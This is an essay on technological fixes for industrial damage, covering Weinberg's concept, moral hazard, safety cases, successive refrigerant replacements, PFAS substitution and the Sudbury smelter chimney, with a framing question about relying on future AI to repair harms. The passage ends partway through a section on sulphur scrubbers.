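# Technological fixes for industrial damage, and what they suggest about relying on AI to repair harms

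## Technological fixes, moral hazard and safety cases

A technological fix is a technical means of solving a problem with little or no change in how people or institutions behave. For example, a crash barrier protects careless drivers as well as careful ones, and a filter on a factory chimney lets the factory go on burning the same coal. People have used such fixes for industrial damage for well over a century. Some ended the harm, others moved it elsewhere or created a new one, and some that engineers promised decades ago have still not arrived.

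Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in technological fixes. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has said he would rather bet on AI solving the climate problem than hold AI back, and several AI developers plan to have AI systems do much of the research on keeping later systems safe. These hopes raise the questions of whether AI can repair harms done by other technologies, and whether a developer may go ahead now, counting on later AI to repair the harms of AI itself. The concepts for answering these questions are older than AI and come from science policy, insurance and nuclear engineering.

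### Weinberg's argument

The phrase "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear research centre in Tennessee. *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) dates the phrase to 1965 and traces part of the idea to the Watts riots in Los Angeles that August. Two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to suggest air-conditioning slum dwellings, since he thought riots came in hot weather. He admitted that this might sound cynical or frivolous.

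Weinberg (1966) made the full argument a year later in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, which distinguished social problems from technological ones. A social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that are bad for society, so solving it means persuading many people to change, for example to drive more carefully or use less water. This is slow because each of them gives up something now for a benefit that society gets later. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore asked how many social problems people could get round by turning them into technological ones. Such a fix might abolish the problem, or only change it enough to make it easier to solve.

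He took his plainest example from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. A campaign for careful driving has to work on every driver and keep working, whereas a safer car protects even the drunk driver, and only the manufacturers have to do anything differently. (They did not all do it unprompted. Congress passed a law in 1966 that led to the first mandatory federal safety standards for cars.)

The other example is the water shortage in Southern California. The social remedy was to make people use less water or stay in wetter places. Weinberg proposed desalinating seawater with nuclear power instead, so that people could keep their lawns and swimming pools. He had "little doubt" that huge desalting plants would be built on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and he expected the water to cost under ten cents per thousand gallons, cheap enough for farming. Only a few small nuclear desalination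 plants were ever built. Johnston recounts that the Johnson administration did not take up the larger scheme of reactors, irrigation and fertiliser works that followed from the idea. This is awkward for the argument, because Weinberg, who knew as much about reactors as almost anyone, had named desalination plants among the devices whose feasibility is relatively easy to assess.

He conceded that technological solutions tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another". A metastable arrangement holds until something pushes it hard enough. His example was the hydrogen bomb, which he credited with creating a fragile peace by making large wars irrational without making anyone more peaceable. He proposed to steady that peace with further fixes, including cheap nuclear energy for poor countries and civil defence. He also accepted that putting a fix into effect takes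 social action, and that technology would never replace social engineering. He thought it could buy time, though the technology doesn't determine whether anyone uses that time.

*The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) describes an exchange in the 1970s between Weinberg and the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer. Burns and Studer agreed that safer cars and the polio vaccine made sense, but they thought poverty was far less tractable and objected that Weinberg's approach suited mainly the problems that earlier fixes had caused. Weinberg answered that social reforms also have side effects and go wrong more often. He may have been right, but Johnston notes that he also liked to use the example of cigarette filters, which he held were obviously better than laws or health campaigns to make smokers quit. Filters did not make smoking safe, while laws and campaigns did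 a great deal to reduce it. Weinberg's reasoning supports the filter as well as it supports the safer car, so it is not enough to tell a good fix from a bad one.

### Which problems a fix can solve

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, and Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, offered a test in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out their three rules, which come to this:

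1. The technology must itself embody most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution.
2. People must be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson developed the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read, two heavily researched practices that matter to everyone. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter for preventing a disease, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. Its effect is also hard to dispute. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, puts measles deaths at more than 2.6 million in 1963 and 95,000 in 2017. Researchers also had something to improve on, because the first vaccine came from trial and folk wisdom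 more than two centuries ago, well before any theory of immunity.

Teaching children to read has no such object at its centre. What works depends on the teacher, the child and the school, and research findings reach pupils only through training, incentives and organisations. Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that no method had become dominant for long, and that there was no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Many reading researchers would disagree, since trials favour the systematic teaching of letter sounds. Still, the second rule screens for exactly this kind of dispute over whether a method works.

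Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, found the rules neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta's electric battery broke at least two of them, because it had no body of theory behind it and no standard core to improve. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules to screen out unpromising routes, which seems right.

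The rules can also favor the wrong technology. According to Hill, Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change in *Three rules for technological fixes* and preferred research on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to research on low-emission energy. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while air capture still operates on a tiny scale. A machine can act directly on the cause of a problem, with an effect measurable in tonnes, and still cost too much to use at a scale that matters.

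Sarewitz later became more cautious about using vaccines as the favourite example of a technological fix. In *The Vaccine Exception* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021), he called them an exception and warned against drawing general lessons from them. He contrasted them with face masks, whose benefit depends on the material, the fit, the distance between people and much else, and is almost as uncertain as it was a hundred years ago.

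The rules apply to a particular technology aimed at a particular problem, so they can't be used to judge AI in general. An AI system that finds leaks in gas pipes might satisfy them. When the Covid vaccines were new, Pielke grouped AI with self-driving cars as technologies that people distrust because it is unclear what problem they solve or whether they work as expected. AI has since become good at a great many tasks.

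### Kinds of repair

Fixes for industrial damage act at different points between the cause and the harm. Suppose a factory discharges a toxic solvent into a river.

The owner can *replace* the solvent with another substance. This removes the cause, and no further fix is needed if the new substance is harmless. The danger is regrettable substitution, in which the replacement also turns out to be harmful, often because researchers had studied it for less time than the original.

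The owner can instead keep the solvent and *capture* it with a filter before it reaches the water. Someone then has to maintain the filter and find a place for what it collects. A cheaper option is to *dilute* the waste, for instance by running a longer pipe into deeper water. The same quantity escapes at a lower concentration, which helps if the substance breaks down and does little harm in small doses. If it builds up in mud or in fish, dilution mostly shifts the harm to others.

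*Masking* suppresses the effect of a harm without removing its cause. When sewage has depleted the oxygen in the Thames in London, boats have pumped oxygen into the water to keep the fish alive. If the pumping stops too soon, the fish suffocate, so someone has to continue masking for as long as the cause lasts.

Last, the factory's owners or the public can *clean up* afterwards by dredging the riverbed. By then, some of the damage may be irreversible, and the owners may have spent the profits or closed the firm.

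Any of these can also exist only as a promise. A *later repair* is a remedy that people expect to undo or contain a harm after they have let the harmful activity go ahead, such as a filter due in ten years or dredging by a future government. Until the remedy arrives, there is no effect to measure, so nobody can apply the second Sarewitz and Nelson rule, and the promise has to rest on forecasts like the one Weinberg made about desalination. The promise can still change conduct. Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet* describes research by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, who argue that promises of new technology have helped to delay action on climate change.

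### Moral hazard

A remedy can make people less careful by creating moral hazard. This term from the economics of insurance means taking less care against a risk because one expects to be protected from its consequences. The standard example is a house fire, and a few invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism.

A house is worth $300,000, and its chance of burning down in a given year is three in a thousand. Yearly wiring checks would cost $200 and cut that chance to one in a thousand. This would reduce the expected loss by two thousandths of $300,000, or $600 a year, so an uninsured owner has good reason to pay for the checks. If the owner is fully insured, the checks still cost the owner $200 but the $600 goes to the insurer, and an owner who thinks only of money will skip them. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, make the general point that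 insured people invest too little in precaution because they bear all the costs of avoiding an accident and get only some of the benefits.

Moral hazard would disappear if an insurer could write every precaution into the policy and enforce it. A policy can require fire extinguishers, but it cannot specify how attentively a driver watches the road. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the insured, an approach Parra and Winter trace to a 1963 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In the example, an owner who must bear more than a third of the loss, over $100,000, once again has the wiring checked, because doing so saves more than $200 a year in expectation. However, the owner now carries some of the risk that insurance was supposed to remove.

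In the strict sense, moral hazard arises between parties to a contract. Parra and Winter note that a polluting firm upstream of a city generally has no contract with the people who drink the water, though they allow that the term can be stretched by treating law and social norms as a contract among everybody. Moral hazard in industrial damage is mostly of this broader kind. The people downstream never got to negotiate a deductible, and the law may also protect the polluter. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard*, some experts contend that BP chose to drill the risky Deepwater Horizon well partly because an American statute capped its liability for spill damages at $75 million.

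Moral hazard doesn't necessarily make a repair do more harm than good. That depends on how strongly people respond to the repair. Suppose a factory releases 100 tonnes of solvent a year into a river, then fits a filter that catches half. If the owner feels safe and raises the discharge to 150 tonnes before filtering, 75 tonnes reach the river. Half of the filter's benefit is lost, but the river is still better off than before. If the owner instead expands because a filter has been promised, and it never arrives, all 150 tonnes reach the river. Moral hazard is therefore most dangerous where the protection people expect is least certain. Experiments are needed to find out how much people actually relax.

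### Safety cases

In several industries, an operator must present a safety case before anyone decides whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator makes a claim about safety, provides evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The nuclear industry has long used safety cases. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant needs a licence, which requires it to produce safety cases. A public regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, assesses them. One claim might be that the reactor will stay cool if the plant loses its connection to the electricity grid. The argument could be that the site has several diesel generators, any one of which can power the cooling pumps, and that they stand in separate buildings so that a single fire cannot disable them all. The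 evidence would include records of test starts, measurements of the pumps, and studies of floods and earthquakes at the site.

Setting out the parts of a safety case separately lets a critic see which one is weak. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. No number of good test records for individual generators would have answered the objection that one wave could reach most of them at once, because that is a flaw in the argument.

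Safety cases rely on some measures that act after something has gone wrong. For example, a reactor's containment building is meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. But the operator builds it before the reactor starts, tests it for leaks and shows the regulator the results. A developer who relies on AI that does not yet exist to repair harms has no such results to show.

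## Replacement chemicals: refrigerants and PFAS

Chemists seldom know whether a substitute for a harmful substance is harmless until people have used large amounts of it for years. Refrigeration has gone through four generations of gases in about a century, and governments have corrected, or begun to correct, most of the harm from these gases. Makers of non-stick coatings replaced one very persistent chemical with a closely related one, and the correction there has been slower and much weaker, a difference that the chemistry only partly explains.

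### From poisonous gases to CFCs

Early household refrigerators ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide. All three are toxic, and the first two can also burn. A leak could kill a family in their sleep, and several such deaths made the news in the 1920s. In 1928 General Motors, which owned the Frigidaire brand, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley for a safer gas. Midgley, who had earlier introduced leaded petrol, proposed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, he inhaled one and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

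He was right on both points. CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, which also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

At that height the ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a CFC molecule and free its chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen, which has two. The chlorine then loses the atom it took and can react with another ozone molecule. Because the chlorine isn't used up, a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

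The worst ozone losses happen over Antarctica, far from where most refrigerants are used. As *Time-varying trends from Arctic ozonesonde time series in the years 1994–2022* explains, other gases quickly bind loose chlorine into more stable compounds. But in the polar winter, a ring of winds isolates the air over the pole, which becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release the chlorine, which starts destroying ozone when the sun returns in spring.

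No one raised the alarm for 44 years, until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, published the theory in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, issued its first global statement on the danger in 1975 (WMO, 2025). British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

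More careful toxicity testing in 1930 would not have helped, because the harm occurred in a part of the atmosphere that nobody had connected with refrigerators.

### HCFCs and HFCs

Chemical companies first offered hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also contain hydrogen. The hydrogen makes the molecule less stable, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the ozone layer. Some chlorine still gets there, and in 1992 the parties to the treaty agreed to phase out HCFCs too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do almost no damage to ozone.

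But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, HFC-134a, which became standard in car air conditioners, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced was several times worse than that. This time the problem was known early. Governments listed HFCs among the gases to limit in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, when the world still used fairly little of them. But Kyoto let a country meet its target by cutting other gases instead, and HFC use kept growing.

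By 2016, HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Montreal Protocol. The growth came mainly from the Protocol, which left users needing replacements for CFCs and HCFCs. In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the ozone treaty, although HFCs do not deplete ozone. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut production and consumption by 80–85% from their baselines, with final deadlines from 2036 to 2047. Substitutes already existed for many uses, and a treaty that limits production suited the problem better than the climate treaties, which address emissions.

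The Kigali Amendment seems to be working so far. The Ozone Secretariat reports that 175 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties have ratified it, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Forecasters had expected HFC emissions to almost triple between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment. But the harm from HFCs was already known when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, nearly twenty years before the amendment.

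### How far the ozone layer has recovered

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The concentration of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has come about a third of the way back down from its peak around 2000.

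The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, attributed to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with as much chlorine and bromine in the air as in 2000. That comparison is a better guide to the treaty's effect than the ranking because it holds the weather fixed.

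The treaty has also slowed global warming, more than most policies adopted to protect the climate, because CFCs are greenhouse gases. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the climate advocacy group IGSD, quotes the 2022 assessment's estimate that the phase-out avoids 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century. The upper end may be too high, because the estimate uses an extreme scenario for comparison, in which use of these chemicals grew without any control. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Kigali Amendment should avoid a further 0.1°C by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100, while the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) puts the figure for 2100 at 0.3–0.5°C.

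The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials (feedstocks), on the assumption that only about 0.5% leaks out. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6% of production, and production for this purpose is rising. If the leaks continue, they could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven). Susan Solomon, who co-authored the study and whose earlier work helped link CFCs to the ozone hole, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery*.

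A 2006 report projected that ozone-depleting chlorine would return to its pre-1980 level in 2049, but a 2022 report moved that date to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to revised models and partly to feedstock emissions and leaks from old equipment.

### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

Industry developed the newest refrigerants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), to reduce the warming caused by HFCs. Sunlight-driven reactions quickly break a double bond in HFO molecules, so they last for days or weeks in the air and cause little warming. Carmakers have widely adopted one of them, HFO-1234yf, for air conditioning.

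Some factories make HFOs from carbon tetrachloride and HCFC-22, which both deplete ozone. *Study Finds Leakage of CCl4 Used as HFO Feedstock* reports that both are among the feedstocks that leak. Making HFOs this way therefore does some damage to the ozone layer, even though they were adopted to protect the climate.

The larger worry about HFOs is their breakdown products. HFO-1234yf turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain washes out of the air and which then hardly breaks down at all. HFC-134a and several HCFCs also produce TFA, though in smaller proportions and over many years. *Growth in production and environmental deposition of Trifluoroacetic acid* (Hart, Hossaini and colleagues, 2026) uses an atmospheric chemistry model to estimate that the yearly amount of TFA from CFC replacements and anaesthetics more than tripled between 2000 and 2022. About 335,500 tonnes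 reached the Earth's surface over that period, according to Lancaster University's *CFC replacements behind hundreds of thousands of tonnes*.

Most of this TFA came from the older, longer-lived gases, which will keep producing it for decades after emissions stop. Estimates of when yearly production will peak range from 2025 to 2100. HFOs are a growing part of the total, and *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe* found that HFO-1234yf may now be a bigger source of TFA in Europe than HFC-134a.

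At present levels, TFA does not seem to do much harm. A UN panel that studies the effects of ozone depletion and its remedies reviewed the evidence in *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*. Aquatic species typically show no effect from TFA at concentrations up to at least 10,000 micrograms per litre. The median in 1,187 samples of German rain was 0.21 micrograms per litre, almost 50,000 times lower, and the highest was 57 micrograms, about 175 times lower.

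This margin is wide, but it is based on limited toxicity data and applies to aquatic life. People also drink TFA, and researchers have found it in human blood and urine. In 2025 the European Chemicals Agency consulted on a German proposal to classify it as toxic to reproduction. *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* emphasizes that concentrations rise as long as emissions continue, so a margin that is comfortable today will shrink. By the time anyone detects an effect, there may be no practical way to remove the TFA.

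The evidence on TFA therefore only partly supports the view that each refrigerant left a smaller or more correctable harm than the one before. As far as anyone can tell, TFA does less harm than ozone loss, because the ozone layer shields all life on land and the traces of TFA are well below any level known to hurt fish. But the harm is probably harder to correct. Once CFC emissions stop, the atmosphere slowly destroys the remaining CFCs and sunlight makes new ozone, whereas no comparable process removes TFA. Accepting a small, lasting contamination to avoid a large amount of warming still looks worthwhile, provided the toxicity data hold up and the amount of TFA stays small.

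Scientists began studying TFA from refrigerants in the mid-1990s, just as HFCs and HCFCs were coming onto the market and long before HFO-1234yf reached cars. They now detect problems with new chemicals much faster than in Midgley's day, but thirty years later there is still no worldwide limit on TFA.

Europe may act first, because TFA belongs to the family of chemicals called PFAS, which the EU is considering restricting as a group. The cooling industry opposes stricter rules for its gases. Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026) describes a study released by a European trade group. The study concluded that it would be more cost-effective to build on the EU's existing refrigerant law, reduce leaks and recycle more gas. The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though fewer leaks would mean less TFA.

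### PFOA and GenX

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals containing bonds between carbon and fluorine, which are among the strongest in chemistry. They repel water and grease, and companies have used them since the 1950s in non-stick pans, raincoats, food packaging and firefighting foam. Most break down so slowly that people call them "forever chemicals". For decades, manufacturers used one of them, PFOA, as a processing aid in making fluoropolymers, the plastics that include Teflon. Researchers have linked exposure to PFOA and its close relative PFOS with damage to the liver and immune system, thyroid disease and low birth weight.

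The manufacturers had some warning, since industry data from as early as the 1960s pointed to risks for people and the environment, according to Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2025) in *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution*. American law required companies to report evidence of substantial risk to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Yet 3M, the main maker of PFOS, did not tell the agency until 1998 that the chemical was widespread in human blood, and DuPont, which made Teflon, repeatedly failed to report what it knew about PFOA between 1981 and 2001. Much of DuPont's conduct became public because a farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued the company. In 2001 his lawyer sent regulators a 972-page file and demanded action.

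The penalties were small. 3M paid $1.5 million without admitting a violation. DuPont paid $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects, when its yearly sales were above $25 billion. The EPA then negotiated a voluntary programme for eight manufacturers to stop using PFOA by the end of 2015.

DuPont's replacement was GenX, a related chemical with a shorter chain of carbon atoms. It does the same job and is also very persistent. The EPA's 2009 order approving commercial production recorded concerns that GenX would persist in the environment and could be toxic. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned from their local newspaper that a factory upstream had been releasing GenX into the river that supplied their tap water.

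The switch to GenX is usually described as regrettable substitution. Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Regrettable for whom?*, object to the term because it suggests an unfortunate accident. Drawing on interviews with people involved in the case, lawsuits, newspaper articles, and regulatory and industry documents, they argue that the switch was foreseeable and benefited the companies at the public's expense. They attribute it to pressure on companies to grow, legal loopholes, and regulators' reluctance to use their powers. Each of these helped prevent data about GenX from being produced or reaching the public.

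Dosunmu and colleagues take a milder view, as the word "unintentional" in their title suggests. They blame industry oversights and rules that had unintended effects. On their account, the substitutes brought some improvement, because many of the shorter-chain ones are less toxic than PFOA and PFOS and build up less in the body, although manufacturers often have to use more of them to get the same performance.

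Cordner and colleagues make the stronger case about the word "regrettable," at least for GenX. Interviews and documents cannot prove that anyone intended harm, but foreseeability is easier to show. Anyone who knew why PFOA lasts so long could have predicted that GenX would last too, and the EPA did predict it. Midgley had no such information about CFCs in 1930, so "regrettable" fits his case much better.

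### Regulating one chemical at a time

In most countries a company can sell a chemical without first showing that it is safe, and regulators must prove harm to restrict it, which gives unstudied chemicals an advantage over studied ones. Dosunmu and colleagues describe how this encourages close substitutes. After regulators spend years collecting enough evidence to restrict one substance, the manufacturer looks for a replacement that works in the same equipment, most likely a molecule with nearly the same structure. Good hazard data exist for only a few of the thousands of PFAS, so regulators seldom have enough evidence to object to the substitute and must start again.

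The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006 and then dealt with other PFAS one by one. It did not publish a proposal to restrict about 10,000 of them together until 2023. In an updated version in August 2025, it also considered milder options, such as continued use under controlled conditions.

Tissue from North Atlantic pilot whales provides an unusually long record of what such measures achieve. Harvard researchers measured PFAS in samples taken between 1986 and 2023 and archived by scientists in the Faroe Islands. They used only juvenile males so that differences in age and reproduction would not distort the trend. Mongabay's *Lower levels of PFAS forever chemicals in North Atlantic whales* (2026) reports that organofluorine in the livers, a proxy for total PFAS, peaked around 2011 and had fallen by more than 60% by 2023. The peak came about ten years after the big manufacturers began to stop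 production, roughly the time ocean currents took to carry the chemicals to the whales.

But the concentration of one replacement, C4 FASA, rose by about 7% a year from 2001 to 2023, more than fourfold overall. Industry introduced it in the early 2000s and still uses it to make semiconductors. Recent studies suggest it may be as toxic as its predecessor. Most of the 16 other PFAS the team screened for were declining, so the whale data do not support the claim that replacements cancelled out the benefit of the phase-outs, at least in the open ocean.

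The whale findings may not hold for people, because total organofluorine in human blood has stayed level or even risen while the older PFAS have declined. Elsie Sunderland, the study's senior author, thinks newer PFAS may behave differently from the old ones, and one possibility is that they collect on land and near coasts. The ten-year delay may also matter, since chemicals factories adopted around 2010 would only recently have begun to reach the whales.

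Some scientists want regulators to assess chemicals by class, so that companies can't replace a banned chemical with a similar one. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, told Mongabay that members of a broad class differ too much in hazard and exposure for this to work. It cited the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which concluded that regulators cannot evaluate flame retardants as a single class. But the National Academies committee also recommended dividing them into subclasses, and it called individual assessments of hundreds of chemicals "unrealistic". The industry is right that treating a broad class as one group would be crude, but this is a reason to choose the groups carefully.

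Better predictions could also help. *Substitution of Hazardous Chemicals* (2024), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, mentions AI tools that estimate the toxicity of new chemicals from data on existing ones. Such a tool might have strengthened the case against GenX. It would be less accurate for chemical families with little data, and it would not have flagged CFCs, because they are almost non-toxic.

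Sometimes the best replacement for a harmful chemical is a design that doesn't need one. After California began banning one flame retardant from home furnishings in 2003, furniture makers switched to related compounds that the state now lists as carcinogens. In 2013 California rewrote its fire safety standard so that manufacturers could meet it with barrier layers over the foam and fabrics that are harder to ignite. Mongabay reports that flame retardant levels halved in about 1.4 years in people who replaced their old furniture, compared with 2.6 to 5.2 years in those who kept it.

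### Who could force the next correction

DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs and also made Teflon and GenX. It fought CFC regulation for years, then announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A worldwide limit on CFCs created a market for the substitutes DuPont was developing, and it bound the company's competitors too. With PFOA, DuPont faced a modest fine, a voluntary programme, and rules that let it switch to a similar chemical. Since the same firm was involved in both cases, its character cannot explain why the replacement of CFCs went better.

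The two cases also differed in who held the evidence of harm. University chemists worked out the danger of CFCs and published it, so manufacturers could dispute the theory but not hide it. With PFOA, the companies held much of the evidence themselves, and the public learned of it only through a lawsuit.

In both cases other people had to prove harm, but governments acted on CFCs before the proof was complete. They signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before an airborne expedition announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty also allowed them to keep correcting it. Scientific panels report at least every four years, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals already listed without negotiating a new treaty, and a common fund helps poorer countries comply. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for that fund for 2027–2029. The Kigali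 Amendment also counts all listed HFCs together according to their warming effect, so there is little to gain from swapping one for another.

No international body has comparable power over PFAS as a family. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, covers PFOA and PFOS but not GenX. In the United States, the EPA set a drinking water limit for GenX in 2024. A year later it announced plans to withdraw that limit but keep the one for PFOA, the banned chemical that GenX replaced.

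The ozone treaty is also easy to police, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere and a modest number of stations can detect violations. After about 2012, emissions of one of them, CFC-11, rose when they should have been falling. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions dropped again within a couple of years. Simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* suggest that the damage to ozone up to then was very small. If most of the gas had gone into insulating foam, which releases it slowly, and production had taken another ten years to end, recovery would have been delayed by about two years.

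Governments are not looking after this advantage very well. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. Discrepancies already need investigating, including one between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, an extremely potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists find in the air. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more research on HFC-23 but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in the regions that have too few.

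## Sulphur pollution from chimneys and ships

The sulphur dioxide from power stations and smelters was an unwanted by-product, so chemists could not look for a safer substitute as they could with refrigerants. It forms because coal, oil and many metal ores contain sulphur, which combines with oxygen when they are burned or smelted. Engineers could spread the gas more thinly, capture it before it left the chimney, or remove the sulphur from the fuel beforehand.

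Close to the source, sulphur dioxide irritates the lungs and kills plants. In the air it gradually turns into sulphuric acid and tiny sulphate particles. The acid falls in rain on lakes and forests, and people inhale the particles, which also reflect sunlight. A repair for one of these effects can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### A 381-metre chimney

Sudbury, in Ontario, Canada, has one of the world's largest nickel smelters. The Government of Ontario's *Copper Cliff Smelter Superstack, Greater Sudbury* (2021) describes how companies there once roasted ore in the open, on beds of logs that burned for three to four months at a time. By the 1960s, sulphur fumes, logging and fires had reduced large areas to bare rock. In August 1972 the mining company Inco began using a 381-metre chimney, the Superstack, then the tallest in the world.

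Smoke from a taller chimney mixes with more air before it reaches the ground, so the same amount of sulphur still comes down somewhere, but at lower concentrations. In the simplest model of a plume, the highest concentration at ground level falls with the square of the height of release, so doubling the height cuts the peak to about a quarter.

Chan and Lusis, in *Post-Superstack Sudbury Smelter Emissions and Their Fate in the Atmosphere*, reviewed nearly a decade of measurements for Ontario's environment ministry. Once the Superstack was running, less sulphate and metal fell near the smelter, but the affected area grew. In the early 1970s, only about 0.6% of the sulphur fell within the surrounding 3,200 square kilometres, compared with 42% of the copper and 69% of the nickel. The copper and nickel travelled mostly in larger particles that soon settled. Most of the sulphur left the region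 as a gas, which rain washes out poorly.

Modelling suggested that in the mid-1970s Sudbury's smelters supplied up to 30% of the sulphur in rain and snow across most of central Ontario, including a lake district that was especially sensitive to acid.

Sudbury also received sulphur from elsewhere. Shutdowns and a long strike kept Inco's smelter closed for most of the year from June 1978, yet the rain was about as acidic as in the following year, when the smelter was running, and had the same concentration of sulphate. Weather varies too much for a comparison of two years to be conclusive, but daily sampling also suggested that the smelter contributed little. Within 40 kilometres of the smelter, Inco accounted for only about 8% of the sulphur in rain and snow. Much of the rest came from industrial areas to the south.

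The Northern Miner's *Inco Cleans Up* quotes Inco as saying that its chimney ensured "minimum, harmless ground-level concentrations" of sulphur dioxide. This was roughly true of Sudbury, except on warm summer days, when air currents could bring the plume down within 3 to 10 kilometres. But the effect on a lake far downwind depends on the total acid it receives over the years, which the chimney did nothing to reduce. Northern Ontario Business' *CVRD Inco plugs sulphur dioxide holes* credits the chimney with giving Sudbury's blackened landscape time to recover. Weinberg hoped technological fixes would provide time in this way, but the chimney did so by harming people and lakes elsewhere.

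American law encouraged power companies to do the same. The Clean Air Act set limits on the concentration of pollutants at ground level, and a company could meet them by building a taller chimney. According to GAO's *Information on Tall Smokestacks and Their Contribution to Interstate Transport* (2011), the United States had two chimneys over 500 feet (152 metres) in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. Congress tried to remove the incentive in 1977. A company could still build an 800-foot chimney where good engineering called for 600, but regulators no longer counted the extra 200 feet when setting its emissions limit.

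The change did not force older plants to clean up. At the end of 2010, 56% of the boilers attached to tall chimneys at American coal plants still had no equipment to remove sulphur dioxide.

### Cutting sulphur at the source

That equipment, the flue-gas scrubber, usually sprays the exhaust with a slurry of crushed limestone. The sulphur dioxide reacts with the limestone, and blowing air through the mixture then produces gypsum, which manufacturers can use in plasterboard. A good scrubber removes well over 90% of the sulphur dioxide, but it uses energy and leaves solids and wastewater that someone has to deal with. Smelter gas can contain enough sulphur dioxide for the operator to make sulphuric acid and sell it.

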